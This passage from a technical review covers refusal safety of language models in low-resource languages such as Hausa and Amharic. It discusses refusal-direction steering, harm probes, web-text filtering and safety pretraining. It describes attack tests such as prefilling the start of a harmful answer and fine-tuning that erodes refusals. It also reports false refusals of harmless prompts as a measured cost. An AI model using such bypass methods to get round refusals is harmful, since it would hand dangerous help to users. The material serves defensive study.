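| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma made most of their gains without any target-language examples, but Llama got worse without them and improved clearly with them. Across the three models, the full repair raised refusals of harmful prompts from 43.9% to 67.2%, while false refusals rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

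Two smaller results are useful for planning data collection. With only a few target-language examples, adjusting the threshold on the existing direction usually worked better than computing a new direction. In some models, examples from one low-resource language also worked for another. Gemma's classifier scored almost the same with examples from the test language (F1 of 0.912) as with examples from another low-resource language (0.908), but Llama's fell from 0.804 to 0.628.

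After the repair, the models still didn't refuse about a third of harmful prompts. For Gemma, the classifier had wrongly labelled 94% of these prompts as harmless, so better calibration might fix them. For Qwen, the classifier had labelled 68% of them correctly, but the model didn't refuse even with the direction added. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful prompts after the repair, but also 48.6% of harmless ones.

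The model may have failed to refuse some Amharic requests because it couldn't write a coherent refusal, even if it recognised the harm. The study's judge counted garbled replies as non-refusals, and Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* that native speakers found severe corruption of the Amharic script in the same Qwen model's output.

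The repair's 32 examples only set a threshold in a classifier. They don't teach the model how to word a refusal, so the repair's success doesn't mean that 32 examples are enough for fine-tuning.

### Recognising harm or recognising a topic

The harmless prompts in that study were ordinary instructions unrelated to the harmful ones. A model could separate the two groups by topic or style without recognising harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, found that prompt length alone gives an AUC of 0.688 on English prompts of this kind.

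They therefore repeated the test with XSTest, a public set whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. On these prompts, length alone gives only 0.534. They trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) on English and applied it to nine other languages. The AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B include these:

| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that sound harmful |
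|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The first column agrees with the 23-language study. In the second, the Amharic result is close to chance, and another model, Aya-Expanse-8B, gave nearly the same result (0.547). The paper describes its 200 harmful XSTest prompts as safe requests, which would make the test meaningless. This is probably a wording error, because the paper's counts match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.

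Bad translation could also cause such a fall. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet Telugu's AUC fell by 0.208, against 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. This check is weaker than it looks because the measure counts shared sequences of characters, so one wrong word hardly changes the score. In XSTest, one word often decides whether a prompt is harmful. A mistranslation like the Bengali one that turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up could reverse the correct label while barely lowering the score.

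Another possible cause is that models split some languages into many small tokens. Qwen uses about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word. Hindi and Amharic both take about five, but Hindi's AUC fell far less than Amharic's. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate this effect from that of scarce training text.

A probe trained on English also tests only whether the model represents harm in another language the way it does in English. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages. They matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure, such as a letter inciting violence and a letter encouraging peace. AUC was at least 0.85 for most languages, including Swahili, even though the models often failed to refuse in that language. For Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell close to chance in the later layers, so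 the models seem to lose the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. A few refusal examples are less likely to help in these two languages.

Probes have trouble with similar-sounding prompts even when language isn't the issue. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) found that probes scoring at least 0.996 on broad data scored only 0.701 to 0.860 on harmful and harmless requests about the same topic. At their original thresholds, the probes wrongly flagged 69% to 99% of those harmless requests. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. A team that calibrates only on blatant cases could therefore end up with a model that refuses ordinary Swahili questions about medicines or locks.

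### Whether languages share a refusal direction

Reusing an English refusal direction in Hausa works only if the model represents refusal similarly in both languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found roughly parallel refusal directions across 14 languages. Adding the English direction nearly eliminated compliance with harmful requests in most of them. The exception was Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, where Gemma's compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

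Oppong and colleagues tested the idea in August 2026 on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the difference between average activations for unsafe and safe prompts in English ($r_{en}$) and in each target language ($r_\ell$), then calculated how much of the English difference reappeared:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100$$

For translated prompts that native speakers had corrected, the results at layer 16 were:

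| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve figures are below 10%, but this need not contradict the 23-language study, because a signal can be much weaker than in English and still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The retained component is the gap between average harmful and harmless scores in the target language, as a percentage of the gap in English. In the two-number example, the Hausa gap is 2.9 − 0.7 = 2.2 and the English gap is 5, so the retained component is 44%. If every harmful Hausa prompt scored 2.4 and every harmless one 2.0, the retained component would be only 8%, but AUC would still be 1.

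The negative figures are harder to reconcile with the 23-language study, which found AUCs far above chance for Amharic and Swahili in the same Qwen and Llama models. A negative figure means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones, which would normally put AUC below 0.5. The choice of safe prompts may explain this. Oppong and colleagues took the English ones from a prompt-safety dataset, the Twi ones from a collection of parallel English and Twi text, and the others from collections of instructions. The differences between safe and unsafe prompts may therefore partly reflect different kinds of text. Repeating the measurement with translations of the same safe prompts would test this.

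Oppong and colleagues also argue that models understand harmful requests, but that this understanding fails to trigger a refusal. Their main example is a Swahili reply in which Mistral offers to find a buyer for stolen goods. They say the model clearly understood the request, but the note beside the full example records only limited understanding. Evidently, even people who know Swahili couldn't settle whether the model understood the request by reading its output.

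Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested three more languages in October, using Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal direction to the model's activations had these effects:

| Language | Compliance with harmful prompts | Compliance after adding the English direction | Separation of harmful and harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
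| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

The last column gives silhouette scores, which measure how much closer prompts lie to their own group than to the other. The maximum is 1, and English scored 0.356. Here the better-separated language was also easier to repair, but silhouette scores are not a reliable guide. Wang and colleagues found that Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.317) than for German (0.218), even though it complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

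The English refusal direction still has an effect in Bashkir and Tajik, since adding it partly restores refusals. But adding it to every prompt may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Ivanova doesn't report how often this happens, so it's unclear how useful the method is. The translations are also a weakness, because Ivanova isn't a native speaker of the three target languages and checked them through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

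The main comparison used layer 30, but Ivanova also found that the Bashkir direction lined up best with English around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) likewise reports that how safety signals are organised across layers depends on the model. A weak result at one fixed layer, such as those for Twi and Hausa in the table, may therefore miss a stronger signal at another layer.

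The studies also differ in whether they measure harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models encode harmfulness mainly at the last token of the user's request, and refusal at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. To show that the two are distinct, they appended a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to make models answer yes, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at no. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova measured refusal, after the end of the request. Balani and Panda describe their probe as measuring harmfulness, but they too took activations after the formatting tokens. Their near-chance result in Amharic may therefore partly reflect a missing refusal signal rather than a failure to recognise harm.

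The studies can therefore all be right, apart from the negative figures. In low-resource languages, models can often tell blatantly harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones, though the signal is weaker than in English. They are much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar. Wang and colleagues' claim that refusal directions are universal holds best for languages in which models already refuse fairly reliably, but developers can't assume it holds for others.

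### Using the check to choose data

A team with an open model can run this check before gathering any training data. It can reuse the harmful prompts from its refusal test and add perhaps 100 unrelated harmless ones and 100 harmless ones that sound harmful, once a speaker has checked those too. The team can then compute AUC with each harmless set, at several layers and at both token positions. None of these studies went on to train a model with the data its diagnosis would call for, so the last column below is an inference:

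| AUC, unrelated harmless prompts | AUC, similar-sounding harmless prompts | What to gather first |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | A small set of refusal examples |
| High | Low | Checked pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts, and perhaps more raw text |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Raw text in the language |

In the middle case, training on refusal examples alone would probably increase both correct and false refusals. If the model recognises harm but represents it differently than it does in English, another option is training that aligns the two languages' representations. If the model's replies are mostly garbled, it needs more training text in the language, whatever its AUC.

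Teams using a closed model can't read its activations, but they can ask it to translate the test prompts into English. If the model translates a harmful Hausa request correctly and then answers it, poor comprehension probably didn't cause the failure to refuse. If the translation is wrong, gathering safety examples probably shouldn't be the first step.

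## How strictly to filter scarce web text

When a model needs more Hausa text before refusal examples can help, its developers have to decide how strictly to filter web pages. Strict filtering leaves a clean collection so small that the model has to be trained on it many times. Loosening the filter keeps several times as much text but also lets in more noise.

### Why raw text matters for refusal

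In *The Language Barrier* (January 2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues traced poor refusals to a shortage of pretraining text. They trained Llama 2 7B, a base model from 2023, on safety examples in five high-resource languages, including English and French, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. All the examples outside English were uncorrected machine translations. They tried both SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores responses and training favours the high-scoring ones. They also tested the official chat version of Llama 2.

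GPT-4 sorted the responses into harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant output. The harmful rate is the number of harmful answers divided by the total number of harmful answers and refusals, so it excludes irrelevant output.

| Training | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| SFT on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| RLHF on translated examples | 66.0% | 78.0% |
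| Official chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

SFT cut the harmful rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by about half as much in low-resource ones, where RLHF had almost no effect. The low-resource drop from SFT overstates the improvement, because most responses were irrelevant. Multiplying the average rates together gives rough counts per 100 prompts. In low-resource languages, harmful answers stayed at about 20, while refusals rose from 5 to 8. In high-resource languages, harmful answers fell from about 26 to 22 and refusals rose from 7 to 16.

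Shen and colleagues attributed the gap to pretraining because the base model was about equally harmful in high- and low-resource languages. The gap appeared only after safety training, even though that training used a balanced amount of data per language. Their reward model also picked the better of two responses only 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than chance.

Their direct test of this explanation was less convincing. They repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text, and the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages. If a shortage of low-resource text were the main problem, the extra pretraining should have helped the low-resource languages more. Poor translation is another possible cause, since the translation model's Igbo was probably worse than its French.

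The weak results of 2024 no longer hold for every model. Plain examples raised the safety scores of both small models that Azime and colleagues fine-tuned for African languages, but their experiment didn't vary the amount of raw text, so we can't tell from it whether better pretraining explains the better results.

### What the filters remove

Developers use several kinds of filter to remove four common types of noise from web text in low-resource languages: pages in the wrong language, boilerplate such as menus and cookie notices, duplicates, and machine translations.

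The first step is language identification, in which a small classifier scores each page for each language and the developer keeps pages above some threshold. This works much worse for rare languages, even with an accurate classifier. Suppose a crawl of 10 million pages has 1,000 in Hausa, and the classifier wrongly labels one page in 1,000 as Hausa. Even if it finds every Hausa page, it also collects about 10,000 wrong ones, so only 9% of the collection is in Hausa. A higher threshold might cut the wrong pages to 100 but find only 700 of the Hausa ones. The collection would then be 88% Hausa, but 30% of the Hausa pages would be lost.

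Rule-based filters check simple features of a page. A repetition filter measures how much of the page consists of repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases. A stop-word filter requires a few very common words. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of Common Crawl survives some widely used English filters:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
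| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Limit on repetition | 45.3% |
| English according to a classifier | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb: all of these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

About half the text passes the stop-word test, but the classifier accepts only 28.2% as English. At least a fifth of the text therefore contains common English words but is rejected by the classifier. A Hausa stop-word filter would similarly pass text that isn't Hausa, because short Hausa words such as "da" and "na" are also common in other languages.

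Quality classifiers score the writing itself. Developers train them on examples of good text, such as encyclopedia articles, and on random web pages or pages rated by a language model. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) applied three such classifiers to 496 million German web documents that another team had already deduplicated and lightly filtered. The most lenient, which tests only for coherent text, still rejected about 40% of the documents. The strictest, which tests for educational value, rejected 94%.

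None of these filters specifically targets machine translation, so a fluent but wrong translation can pass them all. Deduplication is widely used and may reduce memorisation, but Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that it didn't improve English benchmark scores. Keeping only the quarter of documents that most resembled Wikipedia did improve them. They recommend filtering only noisy datasets, and low-resource web text is usually noisy.

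### What repeated text is worth

A stricter filter leaves less text, so a model has to train on the same text more often. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly repeated text becomes less useful. One model with 8.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts new text, was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

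They summarised their results in a formula for how many fresh tokens a repeated collection is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a constant estimated at about 15.4. Early repeats are worth nearly as much as new text, but the total cannot exceed $U(1 + R^{*})$, about 16.4 times the size of the collection.

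Take a pool of 2 billion tokens and a filter that keeps 13% of it, or 260 million tokens. With a training budget of 10 billion tokens, the model reads the whole pool 5 times or the filtered text about 38 times:

$$D'_{\text{pool}} = 2 + 2 \times 15.4\,(1 - e^{-4/15.4}) \approx 9.0 \text{ billion}$$

$$D'_{\text{filtered}} = 0.26 + 0.26 \times 15.4\,(1 - e^{-37.5/15.4}) \approx 3.9 \text{ billion}$$

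The formula treats all text as equally good. To make up the difference, each filtered token must therefore be worth about 2.3 tokens from the unfiltered pool. This break-even value depends heavily on how long the model trains:

| Training budget | Unfiltered pool is worth | Filtered text is worth | Break-even value of a filtered token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2.0 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.2 |
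| 10 billion | 9.0 billion | 3.9 billion | 2.3 |
| 50 billion | 26.3 billion | 4.3 billion | 6.2 |

A short training run therefore favours strict filtering, and a long one favours keeping more text.

These figures are rough, especially for the filtered text. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that their formula greatly underestimates the loss when training fails, as it did in runs with 44 passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues re-estimated the constant on several sets of training runs and got values from 7.8 to 38.7. The break-even figure in the 10-billion-token example rises from 2.3 to 3.7 with the lowest value and falls to 1.5 with the highest.

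The bigger problem is that the 2023 formula lets repetition become useless but never harmful. Lovelace and colleagues instead count repeated tokens as fresh ones and add a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. The simplest version of the penalty is

$$\text{penalty} = P \times R \times \frac{N}{U}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. Strict filtering increases the penalty twice over, because it shrinks $U$ and also raises the number of repeats. In the 10-billion-token example, the penalty for the filtered text is about 72 times the penalty for the pool. That figure stretches the formula, since the longest of the researchers' own runs had 16 passes, but the formula also fitted the 2023 runs of up to 64 passes better than the original did.

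A team that has to repeat its text can reduce the harm by increasing weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut $P$ by about 70%. In a test with 250 million different tokens and the largest compute budget, this lowered perplexity, another measure of prediction error, from 23.1 to 20.3. Stronger weight decay makes a single pass slightly less effective, so it helps only when the text is repeated enough.

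Both formulas describe models trained more than once on their entire dataset. Hausa is more often a small part of a multilingual mixture, and a developer may repeat only that part, which could be riskier. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse.

### Unfiltered pools against a small clean core

Two studies from spring 2026 tested strict filtering directly and seem to contradict each other. Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of Common Crawl and on filtered versions of the same samples. They trained each model for different lengths of time and compared the best results, so too much repetition of the filtered data couldn't explain a worse result.

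With a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. This is surprising because the researchers tested how well the models predicted English, and nearly three-quarters of the unfiltered text failed the English filter. Even after 100 billion training tokens, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text.

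For a model with 1 billion parameters, the point at which the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version depended on the size of the sample:

| Unfiltered sample | Passes needed to overtake | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | About 1 | About 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | About 3 | About 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | About 10 | About 100 billion |

The middle row has the same pool size and filter as the worked example. A model with 1 billion parameters would reach the crossover after about 6 billion of its 10 billion training tokens, so it should do better without the filter. For all 240 trillion tokens of the full archive, the researchers estimate that reaching the crossover would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as the 2025 training run they use for comparison. Developers working in English are far from that point, but a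 developer with a small pool of Hausa text could reach the crossover with little compute.

They also added junk to the smallest sample, some of it random strings of letters and some of it real web pages with their words shuffled. Small models got worse, but after about 11 billion training tokens the model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the normal text eight to one. Shuffled pages may help because they still show which words occur together.

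Aynetdinov and colleagues got the opposite result in German. They combined their three classifiers to select a core of 28 billion tokens, then trained models on either the core or other selections. Each model with 350 million parameters read 100 billion tokens in total:

| Training text | Different tokens | Passes | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
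| Coherent text | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative text | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational text | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Core passing all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| AA High, another team's selection | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The core's lead over the random sample grew from 4.9 to 5.1 points in models with 1 billion parameters. It also persisted when the smaller models read 200 billion tokens, which meant 7.2 passes over the core or a single pass over 200 billion different tokens. The core did have a small advantage, because each selection had its own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the core's used fewer tokens per word, so its 100 billion tokens contained about 13% more words.

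The two results are compatible because the filtered sets differed so much in size. By the 2023 formula, 3.6 passes over the German core are worth 94 billion fresh tokens, and 7.2 passes are worth 170 billion. Each clean token therefore had to be only 6% to 18% better than a random one to make up for the repetition. The RefinedWeb version of the smallest Common Crawl sample has 87 million tokens. A run of 11 billion training tokens would repeat it about 126 times, and each filtered token would have to be worth roughly five unfiltered ones.

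The German training runs also never repeated the lightly filtered text. If documents in the whole German collection average the same length as those in the random sample, the collection has about 390 billion tokens, so even the longer runs covered only half of it. The Common Crawl results suggest that any crossover in German would come only after many passes.

In this respect, low-resource languages are closer to the small Common Crawl samples than to German. Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that about 100 million tokens of filtered web text were available in 2023 for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. By their formula, repeating that text could make it worth at most about 1.6 billion fresh tokens. A looser filter that doubled the amount of text would also double this limit.

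But the kind of noise matters too. A large model can learn random strings separately because they look nothing like normal writing, but a bad machine translation looks like ordinary Hausa, so the model learns the wrong words from it. Mohri and colleagues expect this sort of text to do damage, just as a model would learn the wrong capital of France from enough pages that gave it as Copenhagen. They found little such text when they searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least 12 to 1. That search did not measure how much of the Hausa web is badly translated.

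Their theoretical analysis leads to a simple rule for when filtering improves accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of relevant text that is correct, $t$ the share of correct text that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of incorrect text that it keeps. After filtering, the correct share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of correct text and 30% of incorrect text. If 60% of the text was correct before filtering, the correct share rises to 82%. If 95% was correct, the share rises only to 98%, which may not be worth the lost text. A filter that keeps correct and incorrect text at the same rate shrinks the collection without raising the correct share.

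Both studies measured language ability and general knowledge, not refusal. The German study is slightly more relevant because the researchers also fine-tuned their models to follow instructions. After the longer training runs, the small model trained on the core responded correctly to 19.7% of test prompts, compared with 11.2% for the one trained on random text. Better pretraining text can therefore improve a model's responses after the same fine-tuning, but Aynetdinov and colleagues didn't test whether this also applies to safety.

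### Borrowing a quality classifier from other languages

A quality classifier needs examples of good writing, and a language with little text may not have enough of them. Filtering with a bad classifier can be worse than not filtering at all. The AA High selection scored below the random German sample. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models its creators used to rate and classify pages. Developers may do better with a classifier trained on other languages.

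In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) built a quality classifier on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that turns a document into a list of 768 numbers. Documents with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages, so a small network trained to recognise good Swedish text may also recognise good French text. The researchers trained the network to separate encyclopedia text, instruction data and similar material from random web pages. They then used the text it selected to train 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens.

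A classifier trained on many languages at once selected slightly better training text than one trained only on the target language. In Spanish, average benchmark accuracy was 36.4% without filtering, 37.5% with the Spanish classifier and 38.6% with the multilingual one. In Chinese, the figures were 40.2%, 41.9% and 42.4%. Surprisingly, a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic selected better French training text than the French classifier did, judging by average accuracy.

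These results may not extend to Hausa. The paper's summary mentions low-resource languages, but the researchers trained models only in French, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese, which all have far more text online. They also can't tell whether the classifier recognises good writing or just the formatting of its examples, such as the layout of a Wikipedia article. If it recognises just the formatting, it could reject good Hausa text from forums or radio transcripts.

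The method also depends on how well the underlying model handles the language. Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025), in *Judging Quality Across Languages*, had people rate 511 English documents for educational value and translated the documents into 35 European languages. They used the ratings to choose three large language models, had those models rate 14 million web documents in the same languages, and trained small classifiers to reproduce the models' ratings. The classifiers ranked the translated test documents about as well as the large models, but were noticeably worse in Irish, Maltese and Basque. The researchers suspect that the multilingual model the classifiers were built on was trained on too little text in those languages. The true gap could be larger, because the test documents were translated from English pages and so lacked the kinds of noise found on real Irish or Maltese websites.

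### Setting a filter for a small pool

A team can check a filter before training a model. A speaker of the language reads 100 pages that the filter kept and 100 that it rejected, without knowing which are which, and marks each as usable or not. Suppose the filter keeps 20% of a pool, and the speaker finds 90 of the kept pages and 40 of the rejected ones usable. Half the pool is usable (18% kept and 32% rejected), so the filter is discarding almost two-thirds of the good text. The team should relax the filter or find out which rule is removing good pages.

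The speaker should also note why each unusable page is bad. The junk experiments suggest that a large model can tolerate random characters and scrambled text, although training on this text still takes time. Strict filtering is more useful for machine translations that get the meaning wrong, even if a speaker has to identify the worst websites by hand. Teams training very small models should filter all junk more strictly, since it harmed those models most.

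If the team has the budget, it should then continue pretraining two copies of the same model, one on strictly filtered text and one on loosely filtered text, using the same total number of tokens for each. It should fine-tune both on identical refusal examples and compare how often they refuse harmful requests, answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

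## Whether raw text can teach refusal, or weaken it

Raw web text teaches a model more Hausa, but it may also change how often the model refuses. A base model could learn to refuse from pages where people or chatbots decline requests. But if a model has already learned to refuse, further training on raw text could make it refuse less.

### Refusals in base models

Some base models refuse harmful requests before any safety training. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests in English to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models built on them. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, compared with 90% for the chat models.

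The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This rule also counts responses in which a model says it doesn't understand the request or doesn't know how to help, as LLaMA 1 often did. Experiments on the models' activations give better evidence. When the researchers added a refusal direction to the activations, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction from Qwen and Gemma almost stopped them refusing. In those two models, fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

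One likely source of these refusals is chatbot output. People have posted ChatGPT's responses online since its release in late 2022, so later web crawls contain many of its refusals. Qwen's and Gemma's refusals often read like a chatbot's. But chatbot output can't be the whole explanation, because LLaMA 1, whose training text is older than ChatGPT, still refused about half the harmful requests, though its refusals were short and blunt. People also write "sorry, I can't help with that" to each other, and the prompts labelled the speaker as an assistant, which makes declining a plausible continuation. Even so, Pythia 12B, also trained on text from before ChatGPT, refused only 13%.

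A common objection is that some of these "base" models were trained on more than web text. Qwen2's developers say its pretraining data included instruction examples and text written by earlier Qwen models, and the same may be true of Qwen 1.5. Google removed some unsafe text from Gemma 2's pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is therefore the best test of ordinary web text among the three, and its refusals were the least like those of a trained chat model.

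If models learn refusal from web text mainly through chatbot output, Hausa web text probably teaches it poorly, because there is little chatbot output in Hausa and chatbots refuse less reliably in the language. A team can check its own collection by asking a Hausa speaker to list common ways of declining, searching for those phrases, and having the speaker read a sample of the matches. Most matches will probably come from people turning down invitations or apologising for delays, so the number of matches alone would overstate how much the text teaches about refusing dangerous requests.

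Raw text could still help by teaching a model which requests are harmful. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned base models on responses with the prompts removed. They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each explaining why the assistant wouldn't help, to sets of 1,000 ordinary responses. The resulting models refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on refusals paired with their prompts. They needed more examples to reach those rates, but their false refusal rates were about the same.

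The fine-tuning taught these models how to word a refusal and what the rules were. They must have learned how to match a rule to a new request in pretraining, because the fine-tuning examples contained no requests. The experiment was in English and used models trained on trillions of tokens. A model that misinterprets Hausa requests can't apply the rules to them, even if it has learned to write many refusals in Hausa.

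### Pretraining text rewritten for safety

Developers can also put refusals into pretraining text deliberately. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, did this with English web text and models of 1.7 billion parameters. Their method has five parts:

- **Scoring.** A language model rated sample pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers trained a small classifier on 10,000 rated examples. They scored the rest of the text with this classifier and a larger language model, using whichever score was higher.
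- **Rewriting.** Another language model rewrote pages scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm. For example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. The rewritten collection has over 100 billion tokens.
- **Refusal dialogues.** Pages scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.
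- **Moral education.** The model turned those dialogues into articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Harm tags.** The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages. A matching procedure for generating text, SafeBeam, discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

The researchers then fine-tuned all their models on the same kind of instruction data, including refusals. After this step, even the model pretrained on raw web text almost never answered a harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers trained the models further on harmless school maths problems:

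| Pretraining text | Unsafe-answer rate after maths training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Harm tags added | 8.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning had already taught every model to refuse, so the fall from 38.8% to 8.4% measures how well refusals survive later training. Pretraining also made a difference before fine-tuning. The standard base model completed 44% of harmful prompts unsafely, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one.

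The second row of the table is a reason not to filter out every harmful page. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Another possible explanation is that the safe pages cover fewer topics. Either way, these results give a team with little text no reason to discard every page about crime or drugs. But keeping those pages unchanged still gave an unsafe-answer rate of 38.8%, and rewriting them produced larger gains.

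The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its own figures the refusal dialogues produced a bigger drop (8.5 points, against 5.1 for moral education). Refusal dialogues are also easier to produce, which matters to a team with a small budget. The timing of the harm tags also made a large difference. When the researchers added them only during fine-tuning, the unsafe-answer rate after maths training was about 30%.

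### Safety verdicts within the text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that making pretraining text safe isn't enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into harmful answers. To test this, they invented a small world of drugs and health outcomes and trained models on text about it. Asking what a drug does counted as harmless, but asking which drug would cause heart failure counted as harmful. They then removed every statement that directly answered a harmful question.

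After fine-tuning, the model refused harmful questions when asked directly. But when the researchers wrote the first word of an answer for it, it gave the correct harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time. After further training on harmless questions, the figure was 43.2%. The model had learned that drug B leads to heart failure, and could reverse the statement to name a drug that causes heart failure. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome nearly eliminated harmful answers but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%. Similarly, clean Hausa text about medicines could help a model answer a poisoner's question.

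They instead add a short safety verdict after every segment of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, names the type of harm. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. The fine-tuning examples also contain verdicts.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of English text, with and without verdicts. All the models they compared refused nearly every direct harmful request, so they used harder tests. In one, they supplied the first 20 characters of a harmful answer and let the model continue:

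| Where the verdicts appeared | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Including verdicts only in fine-tuning produced about four-fifths of the total improvement on this test, while including them in pretraining had no effect without matching fine-tuning. This is encouraging for teams that can't afford to label a whole pretraining collection, although the test covered only English.

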